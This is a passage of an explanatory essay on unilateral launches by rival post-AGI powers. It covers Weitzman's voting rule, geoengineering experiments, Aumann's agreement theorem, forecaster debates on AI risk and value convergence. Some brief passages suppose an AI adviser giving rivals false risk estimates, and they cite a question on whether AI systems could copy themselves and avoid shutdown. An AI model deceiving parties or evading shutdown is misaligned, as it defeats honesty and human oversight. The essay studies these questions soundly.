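Only the free driver gets the level it wants. No one in the model makes an error, so the result is the same as in the bottom row of the table, except that the actors choose an amount instead of choosing whether to launch or wait.

Weitzman takes the best level to be the one that minimises the sum of everyone's losses. Suppose a share s of the world's people want more geoengineering than there is now. Raising the level slightly saves each of them 1 − λ per unit and costs each of the others λ. The total loss falls if

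$$(1-\lambda)\,s > \lambda\,(1-s)$$

which simplifies to s > λ. The level should therefore rise for as long as more than a share λ of people want it to. This works as a voting rule, in which a proposal to raise the level needs at least a share λ of the votes and a proposal to lower it needs at least 1 − λ. Weitzman proves that a level survives every such vote if and only if it minimises the sum of losses. If λ is one half, the rule is ordinary majority voting and the outcome is the level that the median voter prefers. He proposes, "somewhat arbitrarily", that λ should be three quarters, so that three quarters of the votes could raise the level and one quarter could lower it.

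If five countries with equal populations want levels of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 8, then without any rule the last country imposes 8. Under the three-quarters rule, four of the five countries (80%) vote to go from 0 to 1, but only three (60%) vote to go any higher, so the level stays at 1. The total loss for one citizen from each country is 3.25 at a level of 1 and 19.5 at a level of 8. The country that wants 8 can't raise the level by claiming to want 80, because the result depends only on how many people vote for more.

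The rule can minimize the sum of losses by counting votes, without comparing losses between powers, only because Weitzman assumes that a unit too much or too little is equally bad for citizens of every country. He calls this a very strong assumption and says he cannot give it a strong foundation. If the country that wants 8 lost five times as much per unit as the others, the sum of losses would be lowest at a level of 2, but the vote would still stop at 1.

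The more serious difficulty is getting countries to accept the rule. Weitzman admits he has no good answer to why they would, and asks what the alternatives are. He points out that the rule has an advantage over emissions treaties because countries would not have to agree first on who pays for what. But the free driver gives up the most by joining, since it loses nothing at a level of 8 and each of its citizens would lose 1.75 at a level of 1. Weitzman suggests that countries should ideally settle λ well before geoengineering becomes a threat, when they may not yet know which side of a vote they will be on. Post-AGI powers might similarly find it easier to agree on a rule for launches before any of them knows who would gain from a launch.

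### Laboratory tests

Abatayo, Bosetti and colleagues tested the free-driver prediction in *Solar geoengineering may lead to excessive cooling and high strategic uncertainty* (2020), running six sessions of 24 students each at the University of Bologna. The students worked in teams of two that had to decide unanimously. Each team stood for a country, although the instructions never mentioned climate change. The teams first practiced in pairs, then played in groups of six teams for 15 rounds.

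In each round, every team received 150 tokens and could produce up to 15 units of a good at 4 tokens each. Two of the six teams wanted the group to produce 2 units in total, two wanted 6 and two wanted 10. A team lost 10 tokens for every unit the total was above or below its ideal. All of this was public. The teams could not predict each other's choices perfectly, but they had no reason to disagree about what any given total would do, so their conflict was entirely over values.

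A team that wants 10 units saves 10 tokens and spends 4 for each unit it adds while the total is below 10, so theory predicts a total of 10. The group earns the most at a total of 6, the median of the teams' ideal points. In the three sessions under these rules, the six-team groups produced an average of 9.8 units, and the teams that wanted 10 supplied 86% of them. The groups earned 82% of the most they could have earned together. Teams that wanted 10 earned about 115 tokens per round, and those that wanted 2 earned about 70.

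The 82% is hard to interpret on its own because it includes the 150 tokens that each team received whatever happened. A smaller allowance would have made the same loss look worse. A group that produced nothing would also have earned about 75% of the maximum, given the payoffs. Free driving was therefore excessive judged by total payoffs, but it was still better than no production. Weitzman allows for this in a footnote to his model.

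In *Solar Geoengineering, Free-Driving and Conflict*, Cherry, Kroll and colleagues (2024) repeated the test with 192 students at the University of Wyoming. The students played as individuals in groups of three, with ideal totals of 2, 6 and 10. They could not communicate, and the groups were reshuffled in each of 20 rounds. The average total was 10.01, almost exactly as predicted. But the player who wanted 10, the supposed free driver, supplied only 64% of it. The other two produced 3.6 units between them, although theory predicted none.

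Cherry and colleagues also tested a version in which only the largest single contribution counted. This is closer to the probe case, where one launch is enough. The average level was slightly lower, at 9.48, but players spent about 6 units per round on contributions that had no effect. When players had unequal allowances, the average total fell to 9.15, although Abatayo and colleagues had suggested that inequality might make free driving worse.

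*Governing Climate Geoengineering* (Ghidoni, Abatayo and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which teams could pay each other to produce less. The payments helped less than theory predicts, with only a modest improvement over the 2020 sessions, whose data the researchers reused for comparison.

These results are good evidence that people will impose their preferred level on others when the rules give them the power and nothing restrains them, but weaker evidence about what states would do. The students played for around 20 euros in the Bologna sessions, and teams could not negotiate with each other, impose sanctions or use force. Armstrong expects international negotiation to restrain such programmes, and Abatayo and colleagues acknowledge that the threat of military intervention might limit free driving.

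### Blocking and undoing

A power can also block an action because of its values. Suppose again that all five powers must ratify the treaty against launches, and that a launch is certain without it. The treaty is worth +2 to A, +1.5 to B, +1 to C, +0.5 to D and −0.5 to E. The chance that at least one power refuses is the same as the chance of a launch in the table, 84% when the errors have a standard deviation of 1 and 98% when it is 0.25. If the treaty were worth +0.9 to all five, these figures would be 64% and under 0.1%. Better evidence would therefore make ratification more likely if the treaty benefited every power, but makes it less likely here because E is better off without the treaty.

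The result depends heavily on what happens if the powers do not agree, because requiring unanimity protects whichever option is the default. If existing law already forbade any launch without the consent of all five, and the powers obeyed it, E would be the one that needed the others' approval. Even with errors of standard deviation 1, all five would favour a launch only about once in 19,000 cases.

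The same three standards apply when a power blocks a project, and a block is not always excessive. If a project is worth +1 to each of four powers and −100 to the fifth, the fifth makes no mistake in blocking it. The block frustrates the majority, but if the powers' values can be compared, it is right judged by the sum, because the project's total value is −96.

If a step is reversible, a power that dislikes it can try to undo it. Bostrom and colleagues mention that this could lead to a wasteful tug-of-war between agents who disagree. The contest may end once the results of the step become clear if the agents disagree over estimates, but clear results give neither side a reason to stop if they disagree over values. Weitzman thinks that if everyone could freely reverse everyone else's geoengineering, there would be anarchy and no settled level of geoengineering.

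Abatayo and colleagues tested this in their other three sessions, in which a team could also pay to remove up to 15 units. Theory predicts that the teams that want 10 will each produce the maximum, the teams that want 2 will each remove the maximum, and the two efforts will cancel out. The teams in the middle would then bring the total to 6, the best level for the group, but the group would earn only 67% of the possible amount because the opposing teams would have spent so much.

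The average total was indeed 5.97, but the groups earned just 34% of the maximum, far less than if nobody had produced anything. The total varied widely, and was exactly 6 in only 4.4% of cases, at or below zero in about 23%, and at 15 or above in about 16%. This variation reduced the groups' earnings about twice as much as the wasted effort did. Abatayo and colleagues think that teams avoided extreme moves to prevent escalation, and that this restraint made the total harder for the others to predict and respond to. Even the teams that wanted a total of 2, which could now defend themselves, earned 33 tokens per round, compared with 70 when nobody could undo anything.

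Cherry and colleagues found much the same. With equal allowances, the average total was 6.06. Players put about half as much effort into the conflict as theory predicted, but their groups still kept only 25% to 50% of the possible earnings because their choices were badly coordinated.

The ability to undo a step is also unequal when the step is a launch. If A wants an untouched galaxy, destroying E's colonies after they have stripped a star system will not restore the system. A can act effectively only before the launch, so it has a reason to disable E's probes on the ground. In doing so, A too might be making no mistake by its own values.

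## Aumann's agreement theorem and what it leaves open

*Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann 1976) proves that if two ideally rational people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal. This holds even if they started from quite different evidence. So the five powers, each with its own scientists and secrets, could not go on disagreeing about how dangerous a launch would be if they were ideally rational, shared a prior, and had common knowledge of each other's estimates.

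The theorem has three premises. The parties have a common prior, so they would hold the same probabilities if they had the same evidence. They update by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. Their posteriors, the probabilities they hold after updating, are common knowledge, meaning that both know them, both know that both know them, and so on. For example, two people have common knowledge of an event if they watch it happen and see each other watching. Powers that learn each other's estimates only from spies lack common knowledge of those estimates, because neither knows what the other has found out.

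### The proof

Aumann represents each party's evidence as a division of the possible states of the world into groups, called cells. Suppose there are four equally likely states, and the probes would escape control only in states 1 and 4. Power A's test shows whether the true state is in {1, 2} or in {3, 4}. Power B's test shows only whether the true state is 4. Each power therefore knows which cell contains the true state but cannot tell apart the states inside that cell. A power's cells together form its information partition.

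| Power | Cell | Probability of escape |
|---|---|---|
| A | {1, 2} | 1/2 |
| A | {3, 4} | 1/2 |
| B | {1, 2, 3} | 1/3 |
| B | {4} | 1 |

If the true state is 1, A puts the risk at 1/2 and B puts it at 1/3. Each also knows the other's estimate. A knows that the state is 1 or 2, and B's estimate would be 1/3 in both. B knows that A's estimate would be 1/2 in any state. Their disagreement doesn't contradict the theorem, because B's estimate is not common knowledge. As far as B can tell, the state might be 3. In state 3, A could not rule out state 4, where B would be certain of an escape. So B does not know that A knows B's estimate.

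The set P consists of the true state and every state that such chains can reach from it, where each step goes from one state to another that at least one of A and B cannot tell apart from it. A fact is common knowledge if it holds in every state in P. In the example, P contains all four states, but B's estimate is 1/3 in only three of them, so it is not common knowledge that B's estimate is 1/3.

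For the proof, suppose that A's posterior q_A and B's posterior q_B are both common knowledge, so that they stay the same throughout P. Write H for the set of states in which the probes escape. P consists of whole cells of A's partition, since adding a state brings in the rest of its cell. In each of those cells, the states in H account for a share q_A of the cell's probability, because that is what it means for A to have the posterior q_A there. If the share is q_A in every cell, it is also q_A in all of them together:

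$$p(H \cap P) = q_A\,p(P)$$

The left-hand side is the probability that the true state is in P and the probes escape. P also consists of whole cells of B's partition, so the same reasoning gives

$$p(H \cap P) = q_B\,p(P)$$

and therefore q_A = q_B. Aumann called the result "mathematically trivial" once the framework is in place. The common prior enters because the proof uses the same p for both powers.

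### Reaching agreement by announcing estimates

A and B can make their estimates common knowledge by announcing them in turn. In the example, A announces 1/2. B learns nothing from this, because A would have announced 1/2 in any state. B then announces 1/3, which publicly rules out state 4. A still thinks the state is 1 or 2, so it announces 1/2 again.

A repeats an estimate that B already knew, but this time the announcement is informative. If the state had been 3, A would have known it once B's announcement ruled out state 4, and A would have lowered its estimate to zero. B can therefore rule out state 3, and it raises its own estimate from 1/3 to 1/2.

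Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, proved that such exchanges always end in agreement if the number of possible states is finite. But for any number n, they can construct a case in which both parties repeat the same conflicting probabilities for n − 1 steps and agree only at step n. An observer watching two powers restate their positions for years might conclude that they were ignoring each other, when each repetition was ruling out some possible states.

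The parties may also agree on a worse estimate than the one they would reach by sharing all their evidence. Suppose the probes escape if and only if two of their components are different versions. Each component is equally likely to be version 1 or version 2, independently of the other, and each power has inspected a different one. Each power announces 50%, and neither announcement reveals anything, so they agree on 50% permanently. If they had told each other what they saw, they would have known whether the probes would escape.

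Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis show that such cases are rare, and a small change to the example suggests why. If the component that B inspected had a 51% chance of being version 1, A would announce 49% after seeing version 1 and 51% after seeing version 2. B could then work out what A saw, but only if B heard the exact figure. Powers that rounded their estimates to the nearest 5% would announce 50% in both cases and learn nothing.

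Proving that the conversation ends does not show that it is short. Aaronson (2005), in *The Complexity of Agreement*, found that two parties can come close to agreement after a number of messages that does not depend on how much either of them knows. A version of the reasoning fits in a few lines. Let X_t be the estimate that one party announces at step t, and X_{t+1} the other party's reply. The reply takes X_t into account, and among all the cases in which the first party would have announced X_t, the replies average out to X_t. It follows that

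$$E[X_{t+1}^2] = E[X_t^2] + E[(X_{t+1} - X_t)^2]$$

where E stands for the average over everything the parties might have learned. Every gap between an announcement and the reply pushes up the average squared estimate, which can never exceed 1 because probabilities lie between 0 and 1. Over T replies, the average squared gaps therefore add up to at most 1, and at some step the average squared gap is no more than 1/T. The chance that the gap at that step is larger than ε is then at most

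$$\frac{1}{T\varepsilon^2}$$

Within 4,000 replies, the parties reach a step where their estimates are at least 90% likely to be within 5 percentage points of each other. This is a worst-case limit, and many conversations would be far shorter.

Aaronson also showed that parties with limited computing power can imitate perfect Bayesians so well that nobody who knew what the parties know and read a transcript of their conversation could tell the difference. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) still lists as open questions when parties who simply exchange estimates can agree efficiently and when the estimate they agree on is close to correct.

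### Would rational powers share a prior?

Aumann traced the case for a common prior to the economist John Harsanyi, who argued that people who have always received exactly the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. Aumann wondered whether his theorem counted against this view, since people who respect each other's opinions often disagree about probabilities. He didn't think the evidence was conclusive, because such people may suspect each other of errors.

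The economist Robin Hanson defended common priors in a different way in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (2006). Suppose again that one power, A, starts at a 1% chance of an escape and another, B, at 50%. Perhaps A starts low because its founders were engineers who had never seen a machine get out of hand, and B starts high because its founders had lived through a disaster. If A accepts that who happened to found it had nothing to do with how dangerous probes are, and that it could as easily have started at 50%, it seems odd for A to keep treating 1% as the better starting point. A can reasonably keep its prior only if it thinks that prior came from a more reliable process than B's did. According to Hanson, rational parties with different priors must also disagree about how they came to have them.

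Stephen Morris, another economist, had questioned the assumption a decade earlier in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory* (1995). The usual theory of rational choice requires a person's probabilities to be consistent with each other and to change correctly with evidence. It does not specify which probabilities the person should start with, just as it does not specify what the person should want. On this view, A and B can both be fully rational and start with different probabilities.

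Hanson's argument is persuasive when a power can see that its prior came from something irrelevant. But it also requires each power to have beliefs about the priors it might have had instead, and two powers could differ in those beliefs too. A may sincerely think that engineers are better judges of machines than disaster survivors are. The powers then disagree about how reliable different kinds of experience are, and they may have no shared prior about that either.

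How much this matters depends on how far apart the priors are and how much evidence is available. Ziv Hellman showed in 2013 that if two priors are close by a suitable measure, posteriors that are common knowledge are close as well. Strong enough evidence can also bring A and B close to agreement when their priors are far apart. Suppose both saw results that were 10,000 times more likely if the probes would escape than if they wouldn't. A's estimate would rise from 1% to 99.0%, and B's from 50% to 99.99%. But evidence this strong about interstellar probes might come only from launching some, and by then nobody could recall them.

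Aumann pointed out that reconciling estimates makes sense if the parties are in effect exchanging information, but not if they have "innate" differences in priors. If B's 50% reflects only its prior, it gives A no new evidence about the probes.

### Hidden evidence, trust and bias

Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, in a passage quoted by the economics site Econlib, describe a person's opinion as a powerful summary of everything that person knows. The summary leaves out how much evidence there was, however. Aumann illustrates this with coin tosses, and test flights work the same way. Suppose A and B each run test flights of the same design and begin by considering every failure rate equally likely. After f failures in n flights, each puts the chance that the next flight fails at

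$$\frac{f+1}{n+2}$$

One failure in a single flight gives an estimate of 2/3, and so do three failures in four flights. If A has had three failures in four and B announces 1/3, A cannot tell whether B has had one success in one flight or three successes in four. Pooling their results would give an estimate of 4/7 (about 57%) in the first case and 1/2 in the second. Until A knows which is true, it may well give its own flights too much weight. The theorem implies that further announcements would bring the estimates together, but only if each power has a view of how many flights the other might have run and updates it after every announcement.

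An announcement makes an estimate common knowledge only if the parties trust each other, since a power may lie about its estimate to influence the others. A later section deals with when it would. Bostrom and colleagues add that the obstacles to sharing data also make it hard for powers to establish what their honest estimates are, and they mention this as one reason to doubt that Aumann's result applies to practical disputes. However, common knowledge need not be perfect for estimates to be close. Dov Monderer and Dov Samet showed in 1989 that if the parties are very confident of each other's posteriors, very confident that the others are, and so on, their posteriors must be close. The largest possible gap shrinks to zero as their confidence approaches certainty.

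Each party also has to believe that the others reason correctly. Aumann noted that people who respect each other's intelligence may still suspect each other of systematic biases, such as those the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had documented. Tversky suggested to him that people may also disregard information because it is unpleasant or conflicts with what they already think.

Differences in values can make this worse. If B wants the star systems badly, A may suspect that B's low estimate of the risk is wishful thinking, and B may suspect that A exaggerates the danger because it wants the galaxy left alone. If A knew exactly how biased B was, it could correct for the bias and still learn from B's estimate. But if each power thinks only the other is biased, both may leave their estimates almost unchanged. A dispute over values can therefore prolong a dispute over estimates,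 even if existing evidence could settle it.

### The same risk and opposite choices

Suppose now that every premise holds, and that A and B have exchanged estimates until both put the risk of an escape at 30%. A would lose nine times as much from an escape as it would gain from a success, which gives it an action threshold of 10%, while B would lose only as much as it would gain and has a threshold of 50%. If each power measures the launch in units of its own gain, its expected value is

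$$0.7 \times 1 - 0.3 \times 9 = -2$$

for A, and

$$0.7 \times 1 - 0.3 \times 1 = +0.4$$

for B. A wants to wait and B wants to launch. Further discussion of the probes would be pointless, because they already agree about the probes.

Aumann's proof uses probabilities and information partitions but no utilities, so the theorem applies equally to allies and enemies. For the same reason, it does not imply that the parties will agree on what to do. A and B will oppose each other whenever the risk they agree on lies between their thresholds.

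Agreement on the facts can even cause a launch. Suppose A initially puts the risk at 20% and B puts it at 60%. Each estimate is above that power's threshold, so both wait. If they exchange estimates and settle on 30%, A still waits but B launches. A would have been better off, by its own values, if B had remained too pessimistic.

The theorem also covers expected values. The proof still works if we replace "the share of the cell in which the probes escape" with "the average of some quantity over the cell". Rational parties with a common prior and common knowledge of each other's expectations must therefore have the same expected value for any quantity that depends only on the state of the world, such as the number of star systems the probes will reach.

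In the original model of the unilateralist's curse, V* is such a quantity, because it is the same for every power. If the theorem's premises hold, all the powers end up with the same estimate, so they all launch or all wait. Bostrom and colleagues say that this lifts the curse. The powers could still all be wrong, but the most optimistic one would no longer decide for the group.

If the powers have different values, there are instead five quantities, one for each power, and the theorem applies to each separately. A and B will agree that the launch is worth −2 to A and +0.4 to B. But if each announces "the value of the launch" according to its own values, A will keep announcing −2 and B +0.4, however long they meet. Neither has reason to move towards the other, because they are estimating different quantities.

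If the five powers could settle how to compare their gains and losses, they could agree to estimate an impartial quantity, such as the sum of those gains and losses. But B could accept that the sum was negative and launch anyway.

The difference in values also affects what the powers can learn from each other's decisions. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) extends Aaronson's approach to parties who report only which action they would take, and finds that they can reach approximate agreement in a limited number of rounds. But an action reveals a belief only to someone who knows the values behind it. When B announces that it would launch, this means B puts the risk below 50%. If A wrongly assumed that B shared A's 10% threshold, A would conclude that B puts the risk below 10%, and might lower its own estimate far too much.

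The theorem helps identify a difference in values. If two powers satisfied all its premises, had common knowledge of each other's probabilities for every possible outcome, and still wanted different things done, their values would have to differ. But few real disputes are likely to meet those conditions.

### A test with forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute has tested how far discussion narrows gaps between real people's estimates, mainly on the risk that AI poses to humanity. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on a 2022 tournament that included specialists and superforecasters (generalists with excellent records in forecasting competitions). The median AI expert put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 at 12%, and the median superforecaster put it at about 2%. Participants had incentives to share their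 best arguments, but after four months neither side had materially changed the other's views.

Critics suggested that the two sides had not engaged for long enough, or that the people best able to explain the risks were missing. The institute therefore ran a more intensive follow-up in April and May 2023. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. They recruited 11 "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters, and 11 "concerned" participants, mostly AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the field. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended some of the concerned group.

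Over eight weeks, the participants debated on an online forum and held one-on-one video calls every two weeks, in which each had to summarise the other's views. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. Both groups forecast the chance that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

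| Median forecast | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

Even this small convergence owed little to the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model. Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the remaining gap, since each group could summarise the other's best arguments well.

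The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts the most. They and the researchers proposed about 250 candidates. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that AI systems could copy themselves and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, reduce the gap between a typical skeptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

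Bayes' rule limits how far some participants could expect to move. A rational forecaster's current probability must equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later, so someone at 0.1% can assign at most a 10% chance to ending up at 1% or higher. But this limit doesn't explain why hearing a well-informed person say 25% had so little effect on them. If the participants had shared a prior and trusted each other to reason well, that figure would have been strong evidence.

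Part of their disagreement seems to come from different priors. The skeptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants started from the observation that more intelligent species, such as humans, have often driven less intelligent ones to extinction, and they gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps. For the 2022 tournament, Karger and colleagues favour flawed updating as the explanation. They write that the lack of movement would be puzzling if the forecasters were Bayesians, but less so if the forecasters were looking for evidence to confirm their views on questions that would resolve too late to embarrass them. In support, they note that the strongest proponents of AI risk made extreme forecasts about the long run but not about the short run.

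The results depend heavily on the question. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about the next thousand years and included outcomes such as a halving of the population or very low wellbeing, the median skeptic gave a 30% chance of disaster from AI and the median concerned participant 40%. Much of the dispute was over timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median skeptic by 2450.

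The experiment had 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed strongly, so it cannot show how often discussion brings people's views closer together. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* provides some evidence from other subjects. It surveyed scientists who had taken part in adversarial collaborations about whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs. About 34% reported some change, 24% reported none, and 41% gave more complicated answers. The scientists rarely abandoned their original theories.

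Accuracy so far has not settled which side to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the 2022 forecasts on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, and both underestimated progress in AI. Both groups therefore have reason to revise their expectations of how fast AI will advance, but the implications for a forecast about 2100 are less clear.

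People can differ widely in their estimates and still agree on what to do. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the median skeptic answered 1% and the median concerned participant 32%. One skeptic thought that a 1% chance and a 25% chance called for the same policy, because both were "too damn high". Two months of debate failed to reconcile the forecasts, but they all supported the same decision for someone who would act on a risk of less than 1%.

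## Whether advanced AI would leave only disagreement over values

Two months of debate hardly changed the forecasters' views, but AI advisers far more capable than people might settle the same questions. One argument about bargaining between very capable AIs is that they would eventually agree on all the facts and differ only in their values. They would then agree on who would probably win a war between them, so they could divide their resources to match the expected result without fighting.

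If the five powers agreed on the facts, that would end the unilateralist's curse but not unilateral launches. A power that stood to gain from a launch would still want one unless its values also changed.

### Whether the advisers would agree on the facts

The advisers would only have to agree on how likely each outcome of a launch is, not know which one would happen. But even that agreement would require conditions close to the premises of Aumann's theorem, which rival powers may find hard to meet.

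A power may have good reason to keep its evidence secret. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi points out that the United States might find it hard to prove that its nuclear forces could survive a first strike, because the proof could make them easier to destroy. He suggests that future powers might use zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique for proving that a claim is true without revealing anything else.

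The same skills could also serve deception. Assadi describes the 2015 Underhanded C Contest, which challenged programmers to hide malicious code in a harmless-looking program for nuclear disarmament inspections. The winning entry could make a detector accept an object with very little fissile material as a nuclear weapon, so a country could have claimed credit for dismantling weapons it had kept. A capable AI might help a power catch such a trick, but its rival would also have one to help devise it. Assadi thinks it is too early to be very confident that technology will favour transparency. He adds that if future AIs resemble today's neural networks, they may find their own code no easier to read than we find our brains.

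Even honest advisers may start from different priors if their makers trained them on different data or in different ways. The powers could avoid this by all using the same adviser, but they would then share its errors. If the adviser were as accurate as each power was on its own, the chance of a mistaken launch in the earlier example, where the launch has a true value of −1, would be 16%, the same as for a lone power. If the five powers instead averaged independent estimates, the chance would be about 1%.

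Separate advisers with similar training would fall between these two cases. If half the variance of each adviser's error comes from a source common to all five, such as a mistake in the scientific literature, averaging their estimates leaves about a 10% chance of a mistaken launch. The advisers would also tend to agree more closely than their accuracy warranted.

Some questions may stay open however capable the advisers are. The power that wants a galaxy full of happy minds needs to know whether digital minds can be happy, and it is unclear what evidence could settle that. The powers also have to forecast each other's decisions, which themselves depend on such forecasts. Even if capable advisers would eventually agree, a power that gets one a year before its rivals could launch before they have capable advisers of their own.

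### Contested facts in today's models

AI models from different countries already answer some factual questions differently. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five American ones, in 100 separate conversations per model. When asked in Chinese, the Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the questions, with DeepSeek refusing about 36%. No American model refused more than 2.8%.

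Between 8% and 22% of the Chinese models' responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for his contributions to nuclear weapons technology.

Pan and Xu suspect that government regulation caused the gap in refusals between Chinese and American models. Since 2023, China has required generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", and companies need approval before they release a model to the public. The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, so weaker technology cannot fully explain it. Whether the question was in English or Chinese mattered less than where the model came from. But the study is observational, and they do not claim to have shown that the rules caused the refusals.

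Other comparisons also find that a model's country of origin affects its answers, though the answers don't always favour that country. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), every model's answers except DeepSeek's agreed that China violates human rights in Xinjiang and that its position in the South China Sea is unjustified. In *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs* (2025), a Korean model's answers favoured Korea's side in four East Asian disputes, whichever language the question was in. But in *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025), the Chinese model Qwen 2.5's answers to questions in Chinese about disputes between Britain and China favoured Britain 42% of the time and China 37%.

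A model may give a false answer even when it can produce the true one. *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (2026) tested five models on disputed historical events. All five made few false claims when asked to check facts, but some made many more when asked to write debate arguments, correct an article or draft social media posts. A power's AI adviser could likewise give its own leaders an accurate estimate of the risk of an escape and give rivals a false one. Making the adviser more intelligent would improve the estimate it gives its leaders but would not make it more honest with rivals.

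Leaders also have to listen to their advisers. An adviser that gives way whenever leaders object will only repeat their own beliefs back to them. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) found that Chinese models kept to their claims about 76% of the time when a user disagreed, and American models about 58%. Neither figure is good or bad in itself, since an adviser should yield to evidence but not to pressure. More capable models were not consistently firmer, which suggests that firmness depends on how developers train a model.

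### The case that values would converge

If the advisers did settle the facts, the remaining disagreement might be smaller than it looks now. Assadi surveys three arguments for this view.

One is that many disputes that look moral are about facts. Assadi imagines a socialist and a conservative who each spread political literature for the public's benefit. They may want much the same things for people and differ over which policies would bring them about, even though their values seem opposed. If so, better social science could bring them together, and by the test used earlier their disagreement is over estimates.

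Another argument relies on moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks of them. If rational investigation can discover moral facts, people in the future may agree about them for the same reason that they will probably agree about physics.

Values might also converge without any such facts. On a subjectivist view, what is good for a person to pursue depends on their own attitudes, perhaps as they would be after ideal reflection. If people's underlying attitudes are similar enough, they might all reach the same values by reflecting in the same way. Assadi thinks this is possible but less likely than convergence under realism, because there may be no single correct way to reflect, and people who start with different values may end up with different ones even if they use the same method.

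All three arguments concern unselfish aims. Greater wealth could also make selfish aims clash less, since people usually gain less from each extra dollar as they get richer. Suppose a power's satisfaction is the logarithm of its wealth W, measured in multiples of what it needs to survive. It can fight a rival for a chance to double its wealth, but if it loses it will be left with bare survival. Doubling its wealth is worth ln 2 (about 0.69) however rich it is, while losing costs it ln W. It will fight only if it puts the chance of losing below

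$$\frac{\ln 2}{\ln 2 + \ln W}$$

which is 23% for a power with ten times what it needs and 5% for one with a million times. A richer power has more to lose and little more to gain, so it will accept a wider range of deals.

The result depends on the assumption that satisfaction rises with the logarithm of wealth. If satisfaction rose in direct proportion to wealth, the power would fight at any risk up to about 50%, whether it was rich or poor. Assadi notes that satisfaction levels off this way because of present human psychology, which may change.

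### The case against convergence

Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill are more doubtful in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). They think that even under reasonably good conditions, it is unlikely that most people with power would come to an accurate view of what makes the future good and also want to act on it.

Health, wealth and autonomy are useful for almost any purpose, so people with very different worldviews agree today that they are good. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters in itself and someone who thinks a good life means getting what one wants will both support curing diseases. With much better technology, they could pursue their ultimate aims directly. The most pleasurable life might be one of uniform bliss with hardly any desires, which the second person might consider a poor life. A power that wants to fill the galaxy with happy minds could split into two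 factions over whether such a life is good.

Some present agreement also comes from pressure to conform. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until 1890, when its president, under pressure from the US federal government, announced a revelation against it. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. A power that controlled its own star systems might face no such pressure.

Forethought compares moral reflection to walking. Two people who start from the same place must still be close together after walking 10 metres, but they may be very far apart after 100 miles. If their directions differ by 10 degrees, they will be less than 2 metres apart after 10 metres and about 17 miles apart after 100 miles. Humanity has done very little moral reflection so far, so the closeness of people's moral views today is weak evidence about where longer reflection would lead. As they reflect, people may also turn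 themselves into enhanced humans or digital minds, and consult AI advisers with different training and personalities.

The comparison assumes that nothing draws the walkers towards the same destination. If there are moral truths that careful thinkers tend to find, or if human nature pulls reflection in one direction, more reflection could lead people to agree. The comparison still shows that more thinking time is not enough to produce agreement without some such pull.

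Forethought suggests that past moral progress may have explanations other than the pull. Many societies have abolished slavery and expanded women's rights, and the World Values Survey finds a general shift away from traditional values as countries become richer. This change may have been a historical accident, or liberal values may have spread because they suit an industrial economy, an advantage they would lose once human labour has no economic value. Many oppressed groups also won better treatment by campaigning for themselves. Chickens in factory farms cannot do that, and companies could design digital minds that never complain.

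A power might also learn what it would want after ideal reflection and decline to act on it. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to achieve their aims, not whether the aims are right. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine someone who buys a birthday present for their partner but suspects that, after endless ethical reflection, they would no longer give their partner's interests any special weight. Few people would return the present for that reason. Other people are simply self-interested, and it would make no difference to them if every adviser agreed about the common good.

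Moral realism gives less reason to expect agreement than it first seems to. If there are moral facts, Forethought expects them to strike most people as strange, so people who came to believe them might not want to act on them. Some philosophers hold that a sincere moral belief always motivates to some degree, but then people may avoid learning moral truths that would require sacrifices. If there are no moral facts, we have no reason to expect different people to reach exactly the same views. Even two people who both want to maximize pleasure would have to agree on which experiences are best and what kinds of minds produce them most efficiently.

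Wealth may not make people less selfish or less ideological. Someone could want galaxies as collector's items, or want more of them than a rival has, and such desires might never level off. Forethought estimates that the world's billionaires, who hold about $16 trillion, could earn $800 billion a year without touching their capital, but they give away only about $50 billion a year, or 6% of what they could earn.

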